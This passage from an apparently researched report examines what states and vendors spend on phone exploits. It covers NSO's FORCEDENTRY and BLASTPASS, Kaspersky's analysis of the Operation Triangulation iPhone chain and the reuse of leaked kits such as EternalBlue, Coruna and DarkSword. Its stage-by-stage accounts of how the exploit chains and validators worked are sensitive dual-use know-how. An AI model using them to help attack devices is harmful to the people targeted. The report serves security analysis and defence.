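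This arrangement changes who bears the risk of losing an exploit. The NSA risked its own exploits, whereas a Pegasus customer chooses the target but risks an exploit that NSO's other customers also depend on. The customer gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the loss, so in Axelrod and Iliev's terms it should be willing to attack at much lower stakes than the exploit's owner would. Some customers behaved this way. In 2020 Bahrain's operator used KISMET on an activist whose phone was especially likely to be examined. The attack came about six hours after the broadcast of an interview in which the activist, appearing with a Citizen Lab researcher, had discussed an earlier infection.

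NSO tried to contain this risk. According to Amnesty International, it limited how often a customer could attack the same person, imposed waiting periods between attempts and monitored customers' systems around the clock for security alerts. Marczak and colleagues argue that such secrecy cannot last, because selling to governments that use the technology recklessly leads investigators to it. FORCEDENTRY supports their view. It was in use as a zero-day for about seven months before the patch, a small fraction of the average exploit life in RAND's study. However, RAND counted exploits regardless of how often anyone used them.

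When a top-tier tool can be rented, its use on someone is weak evidence of that person's importance. NSO's training material suggested infecting the friends, relatives or colleagues of a target who was hard to reach.

### What Pegasus cost

WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 over the attack on WhatsApp users. In December 2024 a US court ruled that NSO had broken federal and California hacking laws, and in May 2025 a jury ordered it to pay about $168 million. NSO's executives also had to testify about prices at the trial.

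Between 2018 and 2020, according to TimesLIVE (2025), the "standard price" for European governments was $7 million for hacking 15 devices at a time. Hacking phones outside the customer's own country cost another $1 million or $2 million. The standard price works out to about $470,000 for each simultaneous infection, and less for each victim if the customer moved on to new targets. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* reports that Shohat gave a wider range of $3 million to $30 million. The CIA and the FBI together paid $7.6 million, the CIA to fund a purchase by Djibouti and the FBI to test the spyware.

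The same account of the trial puts the expenses of NSO's research and development unit, which finds flaws and turns them into exploits, at $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. CTech describes a research team of 140 people with a budget of $50 million. These figures cover all of NSO's exploits for iPhones and Android phones, and nobody has published the cost of FORCEDENTRY. They are still better evidence of cost than any available for fast16, Stuxnet or the Equation Group's tools, where the only figures are outsiders' guesses.

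Selling to many governments made each attack fairly cheap. An NSO vice-president testified that the company had broken into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, and Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, written by WhatsApp's lawyers, mentions up to tens of thousands. If research in those years cost about what it did in 2023, three years would have cost roughly $156 million, or about $16,000 to $78,000 per device for 2,000 to 10,000 devices. This rough calculation leaves out sales, support and servers, but it shows how a business can afford to use an expensive exploit on a journalist.

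NSO's executives acknowledged that the value of Pegasus depended on zero-click attacks, according to *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware* (Swift, 2025). NSO therefore had to keep paying for new exploits as manufacturers patched the old ones. This was difficult to sustain, and by the time of the trial Shohat described the company as struggling to stay afloat.

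### Other sellers, and BLASTPASS

In February 2022 Reuters, again citing unnamed sources, reported that QuaDream, a smaller Israeli company, had developed a similar zero-click exploit for iPhones in 2021. It reportedly relied on many of the same flaws as NSO's exploit, and Apple's patch disabled both. The companies may have found the flaws independently, or knowledge may have passed between them through staff or a common supplier. Shohat testified that in 2018 and 2019 he knew of no competitor that could infect a broad range of Android phones without a click, but that by 2024 he believed some could.

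NSO also replaced what it had lost. On 7 September 2023 Apple issued an emergency iOS update to stop another NSO zero-click exploit, which Citizen Lab had found on the phone of someone working for a civil society organisation based in Washington, DC. The exploit, which Citizen Lab called BLASTPASS, could infect iPhones running iOS 16.6, then the latest version. In 2025 Project Zero published Beer's detailed study, *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, based on samples he had obtained with Amnesty International's help.

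The new exploit began much as FORCEDENTRY had. It arrived in iMessage as a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file that holds a boarding card or ticket. The pass contained two images with the extension .png that were really in other formats. One was a WebP image, and Apple's WebP decoder had a flaw in how it handled compressed data.

The WebP flaw let the attackers write only one small value past the end of a block of memory, with almost no control over what it was, and the decoder stopped shortly afterwards. They therefore had to prepare the phone's memory so that this single change would be enough. Nearly all of the 5.5-megabyte image was data for this purpose, rather than another computer built out of image commands, as Beer had at first expected. The data was hidden in a field where camera makers store their own notes, and processing it made the phone reserve blocks of memory almost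 half a million times. It included a program in Apple's query language, a technique that FORCEDENTRY had made public two years earlier.

FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor, the sandbox Apple had built to stop such attacks, by attacking a process outside it, but Beer found that the BLASTPASS images could work inside BlastDoor.

In late 2024 Beer received logs from devices that attackers had targeted with the WebP flaw in November 2023, two months after Apple patched it. The attackers may have been hoping for phones that hadn't been updated, or they may not have known which version the phones were running, as apparently happened in El Salvador.

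## Operation Triangulation: the attack on Kaspersky's iPhones

Operation Triangulation is Kaspersky's name for a spying campaign that infected iPhones through iMessage without any action by their owners. The attackers chained four zero-days, including one in Apple's chips, and their victims included several dozen of Kaspersky's senior staff. Kaspersky disclosed the campaign on 1 June 2023. Its researchers eventually captured every stage of the attack, whereas the researchers who analysed FORCEDENTRY never saw the final payload from the attackers' server.

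In December 2023 three of the researchers presented the full exploit chain at a conference in Hamburg. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) called it the most sophisticated they had ever seen. By then Kaspersky had reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were already using.

### From an invisible message to the spyware

The attack began with an iMessage that the phone processed without showing its owner anything. The attachment was a .watchface file, the format people use to share Apple Watch designs. Kaspersky told a reader that the file containing the exploit was a PDF, so the attackers had presumably packed one inside the other. The attack then went through these steps:

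1. The attackers used a flaw in how Apple's software handles fonts. TrueType fonts can contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. Apple's software accepted an undocumented instruction in these programs, called ADJUST, which dated from the early 1990s, and a flaw in it let the attackers run code.
2. They used this access to take over the phone's JavaScript engine, which normally runs the scripts on web pages. They did this partly with Apple's query language, as NSO had in FORCEDENTRY.
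3. In that engine they ran a kernel exploit of about 11,000 lines, which the developers had scrambled to make it unreadable. It caused an integer overflow in the part of the kernel that gives programs access to memory, and so let the attackers read and change all of the phone's physical memory.
4. They used a hidden feature of the chip to get past the last protection on that memory.
5. They erased the traces of the message, started Safari without showing it on the screen and opened a web page.
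6. The page ran a script that checked the victim. If the phone passed, the server sent an exploit for Safari.
7. The Safari exploit launched another kernel exploit. It used the same kernel and hardware flaws as the JavaScript one but had almost no other code in common with it.
8. A second validator checked the phone again and then installed the spyware.

| Zero-day in | What it gave the attackers |
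|---|---|
| TrueType font instruction | Code running on the phone when it processed the attachment |
| Kernel's memory functions | Access to all physical memory |
| Hidden hardware feature | A way to change memory that the chip protects even from the kernel |
| Safari's browser engine | Code running on the phone when the hidden page opened |

Larin and colleagues point out that the attackers could have installed the spyware right after the fourth step. Instead, they attacked the phone again through Safari. The researchers don't explain why. The attackers may already have had a complete Safari attack and connected the iMessage exploit to it. The second kernel exploit supports this idea. It contained many tools that the operation barely used, which suggests that its developers built it for more general use.

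### The two validators

Kaspersky concluded that the validators were meant to keep the exploits and spyware off researchers' devices. The script on the web page tried unusual calculations, such as the square root of −1, and checked which features the browser had. It also drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and calculated a number from the pixels. Devices draw the same picture slightly differently, so the number helps identify the kind of device. Kaspersky named the campaign after the triangle.

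The second validator was a compiled program. It collected the phone number, the Apple ID and a list of installed apps, and looked for signs that someone had removed Apple's restrictions, as researchers often do. It also deleted crash reports and searched several databases for traces of the malicious message. It identified those traces using a scrambled list of 40 Apple IDs that the attackers used to send such messages. Kaspersky unscrambled most of the list.

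The attackers had already used three of their four zero-days on the phone by the time the validator script ran, so the validators could protect only the Safari exploit, the second kernel exploit and the spyware. To keep the other three zero-days secret, the attackers had to rely on deleting their traces. The Equation Group took a similar risk when it mailed a CD that used two zero-days to install a validator.

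The checks also revealed details of the device but not its owner's occupation, so a security researcher's everyday iPhone could pass both.

### Writing to protected memory through unused registers

On most computers, an attacker who controls the kernel has full control of the machine. Recent iPhones add a barrier, the Page Protection Layer, which protects the tables that set what each part of memory may be used for. An attacker who can change the kernel's ordinary memory still can't change these tables, and so can't take full control of the phone.

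The attackers got around this barrier with hardware registers, which are small storage locations that software uses to control a component. Software writes to them as if they were ordinary memory. Apple keeps a list of the addresses that belong to each component, but the registers in the exploit were not on it. Larin searched Apple's published source code, its kernel and the firmware of several components, and found no reference to these registers.

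He worked out that the registers belonged to the graphics processor's helper chip, known as a coprocessor. Their addresses were next to the coprocessor's, the exploit began by changing the power settings for graphics, and the coprocessor crashed almost at once when he tried to use the registers himself. Some of the registers matched a set of debugging controls that Apple has for its main processors, but he could not identify the rest.

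To change protected memory, the attackers switched the feature on and gave it the data, the destination address, and a checksum (a short number calculated from the data). If the checksum was correct, the hardware wrote the data directly to that address, bypassing the Page Protection Layer. The attackers mainly used this to change the protected tables.

The feature exists in Apple's A12 to A16 chips, which first appeared in phones between 2018 and 2022. Larin also found it in the M1 chip used in Macs. He monitored that area of the chip while macOS was running and saw no activity.

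Apple fixed this without changing its chips. It added the registers' addresses to a list that the kernel checks before it lets software use a region of memory, so updated phones refuse access to them. Apple's software did not use these registers, so Apple could block them without losing any functionality. The Equation Group's hard drive technique was much harder to stop, because it abused an update mechanism that manufacturers needed.

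### What the checksum was for

Larin and colleagues first thought the feature was a debugging tool and Apple had added the checksum for a little extra security. The checksum came from a table of 256 values that they could not find in any other software. Larin called this "security by obscurity", meaning protection that depends on nobody knowing how it works. One reader of their article disagreed, arguing that the secret table was longer than most cipher keys.

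In January 2024 the researchers added a correction after Hector Martin, a hardware hacker, recognised the checksum as an error-correcting code, which is extra data that lets hardware repair errors in its memory. In this type, a Hamming code, each bit of data has its own pattern of check bits, and the hardware XORs together the patterns of all the bits that are 1.

For example, if three bits have the patterns 011, 101 and 110, the check for the data 1, 0, 1 is 011 XOR 110, or 101. If the middle bit accidentally flips to 1, the check for the new data is 000. The old and new checks differ by 101, the middle bit's pattern, so the hardware can identify the bit to correct. Apple's code does the same for 256 bits at a time, with ten-bit patterns.

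Because of this, the researchers now think the feature gives direct access to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the chip is using. That would explain why Larin managed to use the feature to overwrite part of the kernel's code only once in several attempts. It would also explain the checksum, since anyone who writes directly to a memory with error correction has to supply the check bits too. On this reading, Apple or a supplier built the feature to test the chip, and the checksum was never meant as a security measure.

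### How the attackers could have known

Martin's discovery made it more plausible that the attackers found the feature by experiment. The table is much weaker than a cipher key of the same length, because an attacker can work out its values one at a time. Each of the 256 patterns has 1,024 possible values, so finding them all would take at most about 262,000 attempts, provided the attacker could tell when a guess was right. But the attackers would also have needed to know that the feature existed, which registers controlled it and in what order to use them. Larin and colleagues still regard how they learned this as a mystery.

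Another possibility is that Apple revealed the feature by mistake. In an email to a journalist, quoted by Clubic, Larin said his team was considering accidental disclosure in old firmware or source code, as well as reverse engineering of the hardware. In 2019 he had described a similar case, in which he broke into the Blu-ray drives of Sony's PlayStation consoles through registers that Sony no longer used but that he understood because older firmware had used them. He doubts that this happened with Apple's feature, because the graphics coprocessor is fairly recent and he thinks no firmware that Apple shipped ever used the registers. But he can't rule out that a reference to them appeared briefly in one release.

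The attackers may also have obtained internal documents, by theft or from an insider. Several readers of Kaspersky's article suggested this, and some claimed that Apple had built a backdoor for the NSA. Documents would account for the attackers' knowledge better than experiments would, since they would give the location, purpose and order of the registers all at once. But there is no direct evidence that the attackers had any. Larin and colleagues don't know whether Apple designed the feature or bought it as part of another company's component, so any leak may have come from outside Apple.

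Investigators had the same question about the Equation Group's hard drive module and could not answer it in that case either. A state with many agents and many hacked companies has more ways to get such information than a private developer does, which is one reason to think a state was behind the chain.

### How Kaspersky noticed the attack

In early 2023, Kaspersky's network monitoring system detected unusual traffic from iPhones on the Wi-Fi at the company's Moscow headquarters. Each phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers and downloaded a few kilobytes. It then exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute and had a longer session with another. The traffic stopped when the owner restarted the phone. The content was encrypted, so the researchers could see only where the data went, how much there was and when it was sent.

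The researchers collected the phones and made ordinary backups, because the available forensic tools could not copy the full contents of recent models. The attackers might have been listening through the phones' microphones and reading the staff's email, so the researchers met in person, with their phones in airplane mode and sometimes in bags that block radio signals.

Kaspersky's researchers knew that Citizen Lab had found FORCEDENTRY in a backup, but this time the attackers had deleted their files. A record of how much data each program had used remained, and it listed BackupAgent, a program that Apple had abandoned years earlier and that should not have been running. The researchers could then identify infected phones from their backups, and they later released a free tool that let anyone do the same.

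### How it captured every stage

An infection did not survive a restart, so the attackers sent a new message soon after the phone restarted (Tsai, 2023). This gave the researchers repeated chances to catch the attack. They first logged in to a spare Mac with the Apple IDs of colleagues the attackers had targeted, hoping to intercept the next message. A phone was infected again, but the Mac recorded nothing, and the researchers never found out why.

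The researchers then sent the traffic of several phones through their own server, which could decrypt and alter much of it. They received an automatic alert whenever one of the phones became infected. They first caught the script that checked the victim, but it encrypted its messages with a random key that existed only in the phone's memory. The researchers changed the script on its way to the phone so that it used a key they had chosen. At the next infection, they could read the reply from the attackers' server, which contained the Safari exploit, the second kernel exploit and the second validator.

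The researchers still lacked the original attachment. The attackers' second validator searched for .watchface files to delete, so the researchers knew to look for that file type. iMessage stores an encrypted attachment on Apple's iCloud servers and sends the key separately. The researchers damaged a few bytes of the file while the phone was downloading it. The phone could not open the attachment, so the exploit never ran and never deleted the key. The researchers then took the key from a backup and decrypted their undamaged copy of the file.

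Kaspersky's researchers obtained the spyware and its extra modules in a similar way, by disabling or replacing the encryption at each stage. Their program for altering the traffic grew from 30 lines to about 400. The investigation took more than six months, according to Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026).

Some of the attackers' precautions therefore worked against them. Spyware that ran only in memory left no file for an investigator to find, but the attackers had to send their best exploits again after every restart. They did so for months while the researchers watched. This was especially risky because the victims' own colleagues monitored the network.

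### What the spyware collected, and for how long

Kaspersky calls the spyware TriangleDB. The operators' first commands copied and then deleted logs that might reveal the infection. Modules then stole saved passwords, WhatsApp and Telegram messages, and location data. Without GPS, the spyware could estimate the phone's position from the mobile network. One module extracted details about photos, such as the estimated age and sex of the people in them. Another recorded through the microphone, apparently for three hours by default. It did not record if the battery was at 10 per cent or less, and the operators could set it to stop whenever the screen came on.

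The oldest infections Kaspersky found date from 2019, and the campaign was still running in June 2023, according to the company's first report, reproduced in GIXtools' *Operation Triangulation* (2023). The exploit chain Kaspersky captured supports chips and versions of iOS that did not exist in 2019, so the developers must have updated or replaced parts of it. Some modules also had code for versions of iOS older than 8.0, which were common only before 2015, so the developers had probably been working on this spyware, or a predecessor, for most of a decade.

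The attackers also kept their victims' phones vulnerable. Kaspersky's *A matter of triangulation* (2023) describes infected phones that could no longer update iOS. A phone stuck on an earlier version stayed exposed even though Apple had quietly removed the old font instruction in iOS 16.3 in January 2023, months before Kaspersky went public. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* adds that Apple removed it from iOS 15 only in July, after Kaspersky had reported it. According to SecurityWeek, the first patches that followed Kaspersky's disclosure came out in late June.

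None of Kaspersky's reports estimates what the operation cost. NSO's research budget is the nearest comparison with a published figure, but it covered work for many customers and also paid for Android exploits.

### Why attack a security company

Kaspersky said that several dozen of its employees' iPhones had been infected. According to its *Connecting the dots*, the phones belonged to senior and middle managers and researchers in Russia, Europe, the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. The company was confident that it was not the main target, but it did not publish a list of other victims. If it was right, the attackers had built the exploit chain for other people and added Kaspersky with little extra development work, though doing so put the whole operation at risk.

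Attackers had used zero-days against Kaspersky before. In June 2015 the company announced that attackers had broken into its internal network with malware it called Duqu 2.0. The name came from Duqu, a spying tool discovered in 2011 that shared code with Stuxnet. Kaspersky believed the attackers had used up to three zero-days and wanted information about its technology and current investigations. Duqu 2.0 also ran almost entirely in memory, and infected servers could reinfect computers after they restarted. Kaspersky found the same malware at places connected with the international negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

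The 2015 intrusion shows what a state can gain from spying on such a company. Kaspersky's researchers had exposed the Equation Group only four months before they announced the intrusion. A state that knows what they are investigating can learn which of its own operations are about to become public, and withdraw or change its tools in time. It can also learn what Kaspersky's products detect, which helps it evade them on other victims' computers. Kaspersky is a Russian company with hundreds of millions of users, so a foreign intelligence agency might also want to know how closely it works with the Russian government. A hacked phone helps with all of this because it can record conversations that staff would not put in writing.

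Even so, the decision was risky. Few targets are more technically sophisticated than Kaspersky, and the NSA's FoxAcid rules might have ruled out using a rare zero-day against it for that reason. Whoever ran Triangulation either valued these victims very highly or thought discovery was unlikely. The second explanation is quite believable, because the attackers had apparently escaped notice for four years and Apple does not let antivirus products inspect an iPhone the way they inspect a Windows computer. Kaspersky complained that iOS is a "black box" in which spyware can hide for years. The attackers seem to have hidden well on the phones but not in the network traffic.

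### The Russian accusation and Apple's denial

On the day of Kaspersky's disclosure, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) accused American intelligence of hacking several thousand iPhones. It said the victims included Russian citizens and diplomats in Russia from Israel, Syria, China and NATO members. According to Rudnitsky (2023), the FSB did not name the agency responsible but claimed that Apple worked closely with the NSA. According to a translation in *Russia accuses Apple of helping US spy on iPhone users* (Bicheno, 2023), the FSB said the malware used "software vulnerabilities provided by the manufacturer".

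Apple said it had never helped a government put a backdoor into its products and never would. The NSA declined to comment. Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023) noted that the FSB had published none of the technical details that Western governments usually provide with such accusations. The foreign policy expert Oleg Shakirov called the accusation "quasi-attribution", a habit of the Russian authorities, according to The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023).

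Kaspersky would not support the accusation. "It's very hard to attribute anything to anyone," one of its staff told Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, *Russia says US hacked thousands of Apple phones in spy plot* (2023). A company spokesperson said that Russia's national centre for computer incidents had published the same technical traces that Kaspersky had found. This suggests that the FSB and Kaspersky were describing the same campaign, but it isn't evidence of who ran it.

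The hidden hardware feature does not prove that Apple helped. A company that wanted to let an intelligence agency in would not need to leave a testing feature in its chips and then wait for the agency to find three other flaws. Apple also removed the font instruction while the campaign was still running. That would be odd for a partner, although one team might not have known what another was doing.

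### Evidence from 2026

Better evidence about the origin of the tools appeared in March 2026, after Google published an analysis of an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. One of them said that when Triangulation became public in 2023, colleagues at Trenchant believed at least one of the zero-days it used was theirs. Trenchant sells only to the US government and its Five Eyes allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom).

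Larin was unconvinced at first. He told TechCrunch that Kaspersky could not attribute the campaign to any known group or developer. Details of the flaws that both kits used had long been public, so anyone could have written new exploits for them. He partly changed his view later that month, after his team examined the code. One of Coruna's kernel exploits was an updated version of the one in Triangulation, and Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both kits. It still did not name the author or a country.

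Together these findings suggest that an American contractor supplied at least some of Triangulation's exploits, and that the United States or a close ally used them. Kaspersky had the code for both Triangulation and Coruna, so the link between them is strong. The link from Coruna to Trenchant is weaker because it depends mostly on anonymous former employees, and TechCrunch says it is unclear how much of the kit Trenchant made. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) overstates the article by saying it shows that Coruna is "definitely" American.

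A Trenchant manager later sold some of the company's tools to a Russian broker, so other states could have obtained them. But his sales began in 2022, and the oldest traces of Triangulation date from 2019.

TechCrunch also points out that Kaspersky's logo for the campaign, an apple made of triangles, looks like the L3Harris logo, and that Kaspersky has hinted at culprits through its artwork before. This is very weak evidence, since the triangle in the validator explains the design just as well.

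## What happened to the tools after they were exposed

A state may lose the use of a tool once it is exposed, but other people can keep using it for years. This happened with two collections of exploits: the Equation Group's tools, which the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017, and Coruna, an iPhone kit that contains an updated version of an exploit used in Operation Triangulation. In both cases, the largest known attacks came after the manufacturer had patched the flaws.

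### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they put some of the Equation Group's tools online for free and offered to auction others. On 14 April 2017 they published a set of Windows tools, including an exploit named EternalBlue. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools.

EternalBlue used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An attacker who could reach that service over a network could take control of the computer without the user doing anything. According to iVerify (2026), a company that detects spyware on phones, the NSA used the exploit for years and chose not to report the flaw. Microsoft learned of the flaw only after the theft and released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak.

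Two large attacks followed the leak:

- **WannaCry**, on 12 May 2017, encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, infected more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries, and disrupted hospitals in England. The risk-modelling company Cyence put the losses at about $4 billion, while other estimates were in the hundreds of millions. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.
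- **NotPetya**, on 27 June 2017, began with a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to multinational companies such as Maersk and Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

These totals are rough, and EternalBlue caused only part of the damage from NotPetya, which also stole passwords and used them to reach patched computers. Without the leak, though, both attackers would have needed another way to spread their malware so quickly. Later that year, criminals also added the exploit to Retefe, a program that steals banking details.

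Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out this kind of harm because it values a tool only by what its owner gains. The NSA lost a useful exploit, and other states then used it against companies and hospitals in the United States and allied countries. Using the exploit less would not have prevented this, since the attackers got it through a theft from the agency's stock, and even a tool that a state never uses can be stolen.

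### Coruna's three known users

Google described Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, on 3 March 2026. Its 23 exploits form five full chains for iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). When someone opens a web page carrying the kit, a script checks the phone's model, its iOS version and whether it is a real device, then loads matching exploits. The script stops if the owner is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that disables features attackers often abuse.

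Google saw three groups use the kit in 2025.

| Period | User | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | A small number of chosen targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | A criminal group operating from China | Any vulnerable iPhone whose owner visited its fake finance websites |

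Even the first of these users relied on a Safari flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024. Google captured the exploit in February 2025, when it could work only on phones that had missed more than a year of updates.

The criminals installed their own spyware at the end of the chain. It searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases that unlock them. Its log messages were in Chinese, while the exploits had detailed notes in native English. A group could therefore use the kit without being able to write a similar one.

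One operator also put the developers' test version on a website by mistake. It still contained their internal names, which is how Google learned the name Coruna. Google does not say how the operator got this version. Attackers who had only copied the kit from a live website would probably not have had it, so someone with access to the developers' files may have passed it on.

### The code it shares with Triangulation

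Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were zero-days in Operation Triangulation. One is the integer overflow in the kernel, and the other is the hidden hardware feature. That alone did not convince Larin that Coruna and Operation Triangulation were linked. But some of the websites that Google listed were still working, and Kaspersky's researchers used them to collect the kit's components.

Kaspersky found four kernel exploits in the kit besides the updated one from Triangulation. All five share a framework, the surrounding code that identifies the phone, gets past defences and gives later stages access to the kernel. The developers wrote two of the four after Kaspersky discovered Triangulation.

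The updated exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023, even though the flaws it uses no longer worked on that version of iOS. According to Kaspersky, the developers built all five exploits from the same source code, so the checks they added for the newer exploits also appeared in the old one when they rebuilt it.

Kaspersky is confident that the kernel exploits in both kits had the same author, but is less certain about the rest. In its technical analysis, it assumes that Coruna is an updated version of a framework that Triangulation used "at least to some extent", while its press release presents this as a finding. Shared code in other parts of the kit supports the broader claim, but Kaspersky has not published a comparison of every component.

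Google's list of the exploits also shows how the developers dealt with patches. Coruna has five ways around the Page Protection Layer, which Triangulation also had to bypass.

| Developers' name | Versions of iOS it targeted | Versions with Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Quark | 13 | 14.5 |
| Gallium, which uses the hidden feature from Triangulation | 14 | 15.7.8 and 16.6 |
| Carbone | 15.0 to 16.7.6 | 17.0 |
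| Sparrow | 17.0 to 17.3 | 16.7.6 and 17.4 |
| Rocket | 17.1 to 17.4 | 16.7.8 and 17.5 |

Apple blocked the hidden feature in iOS 16.6, but phones with that update were still vulnerable to Carbone. The developers kept producing working iPhone exploits after Triangulation was discovered, and they added support for new iPhone processors within months.

### What the Trenchant case established

Former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. A few months earlier, one of its managers, Peter Williams, had pleaded guilty to selling its tools. Williams had previously worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA. Trenchant grew out of two Australian companies, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, that L3Harris bought in 2018.

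According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted stealing eight "cyber-exploit components" over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him on 24 February 2026.

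Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* draws on court records to describe how Williams stole the code. Trenchant kept it on an air-gapped network. Williams copied it to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the buyer. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had a component of one of its products. It put Williams, by then the general manager, in charge of the internal inquiry, which found that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet but found no other breach of the secure network. Williams signed another sales contract in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

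Williams's contracts are also rare evidence of exploit prices. He agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000 in April 2022 and another for $2 million in December 2023. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, though court records confirm only about $1.3 million in payments. Both totals are far below the $35 million loss, but sale proceeds and losses measure different things. It is unclear how the loss was calculated, and Williams had told the FBI that just two of the tools accounted for about that much.

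None of this proves that Williams sold Coruna. The claims that connect him to it rest on evidence of very different strength.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Williams sold stolen exploit components to a Russian broker | His guilty plea |
| The broker was Operation Zero, which resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user | The US Treasury's announcement of sanctions |
| Trenchant wrote at least part of Coruna | Two anonymous former employees |
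| Coruna, or part of it, was among the tools that Williams sold | Inference |

The court did not name the buyer. CyberScoop reports that prosecutors called it "Company 3", but that details they read out at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero. Neither the Department of Justice nor Google connects the case to Coruna. Schneier writes that "it seems" a Trenchant employee sold the kit to the Russian government. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) describes Coruna as "directly tied" to Williams but cites no evidence beyond his conviction.

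The inference is reasonable. Williams sold to a Russian broker from 2022 to 2025, the broker advertised that the Russian government was a customer, and a suspected Russian group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. But the evidence has gaps. Williams admitted to at least eight components, whereas Coruna has 23 exploits, although one component might contain several. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, and nobody has publicly explained how that company got the kit. It may have bought the kit from a broker, or the kit may have leaked separately.

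### A market for used exploits

Google says it is unclear how Coruna passed between its three users, but sees signs of "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The Williams case shows part of such a market. According to Zetter, Williams learned while he was still selling tools that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He then sold at least one more tool.

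A second kit, DarkSword, appeared two weeks after Google's report. It combined six flaws to attack iPhones running versions of iOS 18, and iVerify found it on the same servers that the suspected Russian group had used for Coruna. The operators had left its code unprotected, with Russian comments on the server and English instructions in the kit. iVerify concluded that the developer and the operator were probably different. It suggested that the operators may have been careless because they thought nobody would detect them, because they had so many exploits that losing one did not matter, or because they did not know what the kit was worth.

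Each of these would make an attacker use a tool more freely than the NSA's FoxAcid rules allowed, and so would a low price. Someone who buys an exploit after a state has used it pays little of the cost of developing it, and a patch may already have reduced its value. Such a buyer has little reason to save the exploit for an important target and gains more by using it at once on as many people as possible, as the criminals did with Coruna.

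Publicity then spread these kits further. According to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026), a newer version of DarkSword appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of its disclosure. Smalley reports that by November 2026 criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75 per cent of the spyware infections that iVerify detected, and that Coruna had helped them steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. iVerify sells protection against such attacks, and its figures come from people who chose to scan their phones, so they are a poor guide to how common infections are but better evidence of who now uses the kits.

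Attackers found efficient ways to deliver the exposed tools. On 16 November 2026 someone exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to test changes to their websites, and added malicious code to the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. The code sent Coruna and DarkSword to visitors with iPhones, according to Help Net Security's *Malware spread through Optimizely hits 178 organizations, including BBC, CNN and Zoom* (2026). The attackers are known to have made only about $7,150 in cryptocurrency, and one firm that investigated said it had not shown that any victim's iPhone was compromised.

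### What a patch ends

A patch protects only the devices that receive it. iVerify estimated that in March 2026 up to 270 million iPhones were still running versions of iOS that DarkSword could attack. An intelligence agency usually targets a particular person, and if that person's phone is up to date, the exploit fails, as it did against the Salvadoran journalist Carlos Martínez. A thief can attack any phone that is still vulnerable, so an exploit can stay profitable for years after it has lost most of its value for espionage.

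The framework outlasts the flaws because the developers can add new exploits to it. Coruna's developers did this after Triangulation, and criminals may be doing something similar with DarkSword. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a group that bought online ads to lead people to pages with iPhone exploits. The group's leaked code chose among four kits according to the visitor's version of iOS. One kit, GhostWave, reused DarkSword's loading code to attack phones already patched against DarkSword. Some of GhostWave's files were missing from the leak, so it is uncertain how well it worked.

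Methods can last even longer. Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques that they can combine with newly discovered flaws. In an earlier example, attackers kept using Apple's query language after Apple patched FORCEDENTRY.

But frameworks and methods also need maintenance. Coruna contains five ways around pointer authentication, a defence against attackers who try to redirect a running program, because none of them worked on every version of iOS. The buyer of Williams's exploits offered him contracts with further payments if the code kept working, and in one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

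Coruna's later users seem to lack that support. No published analysis shows them extending it beyond the iOS versions its developers covered. The group that Roshan and Stein studied used a different kit, SilkPath, for the next versions, and a comment in its code says it "fills post-Coruna gap". A stolen framework is most valuable to people who can keep updating it, and Apple can also change the defences that the framework's methods were designed to defeat.

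## What the five cases show about what states will spend

No government has published what any of the five operations cost, but analysts have worked out what each one needed, how long it stayed hidden and what led to its discovery.

| Case | Target | What the attacker wanted | Defence in the way | Scarce ingredient | Time in use before discovery | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
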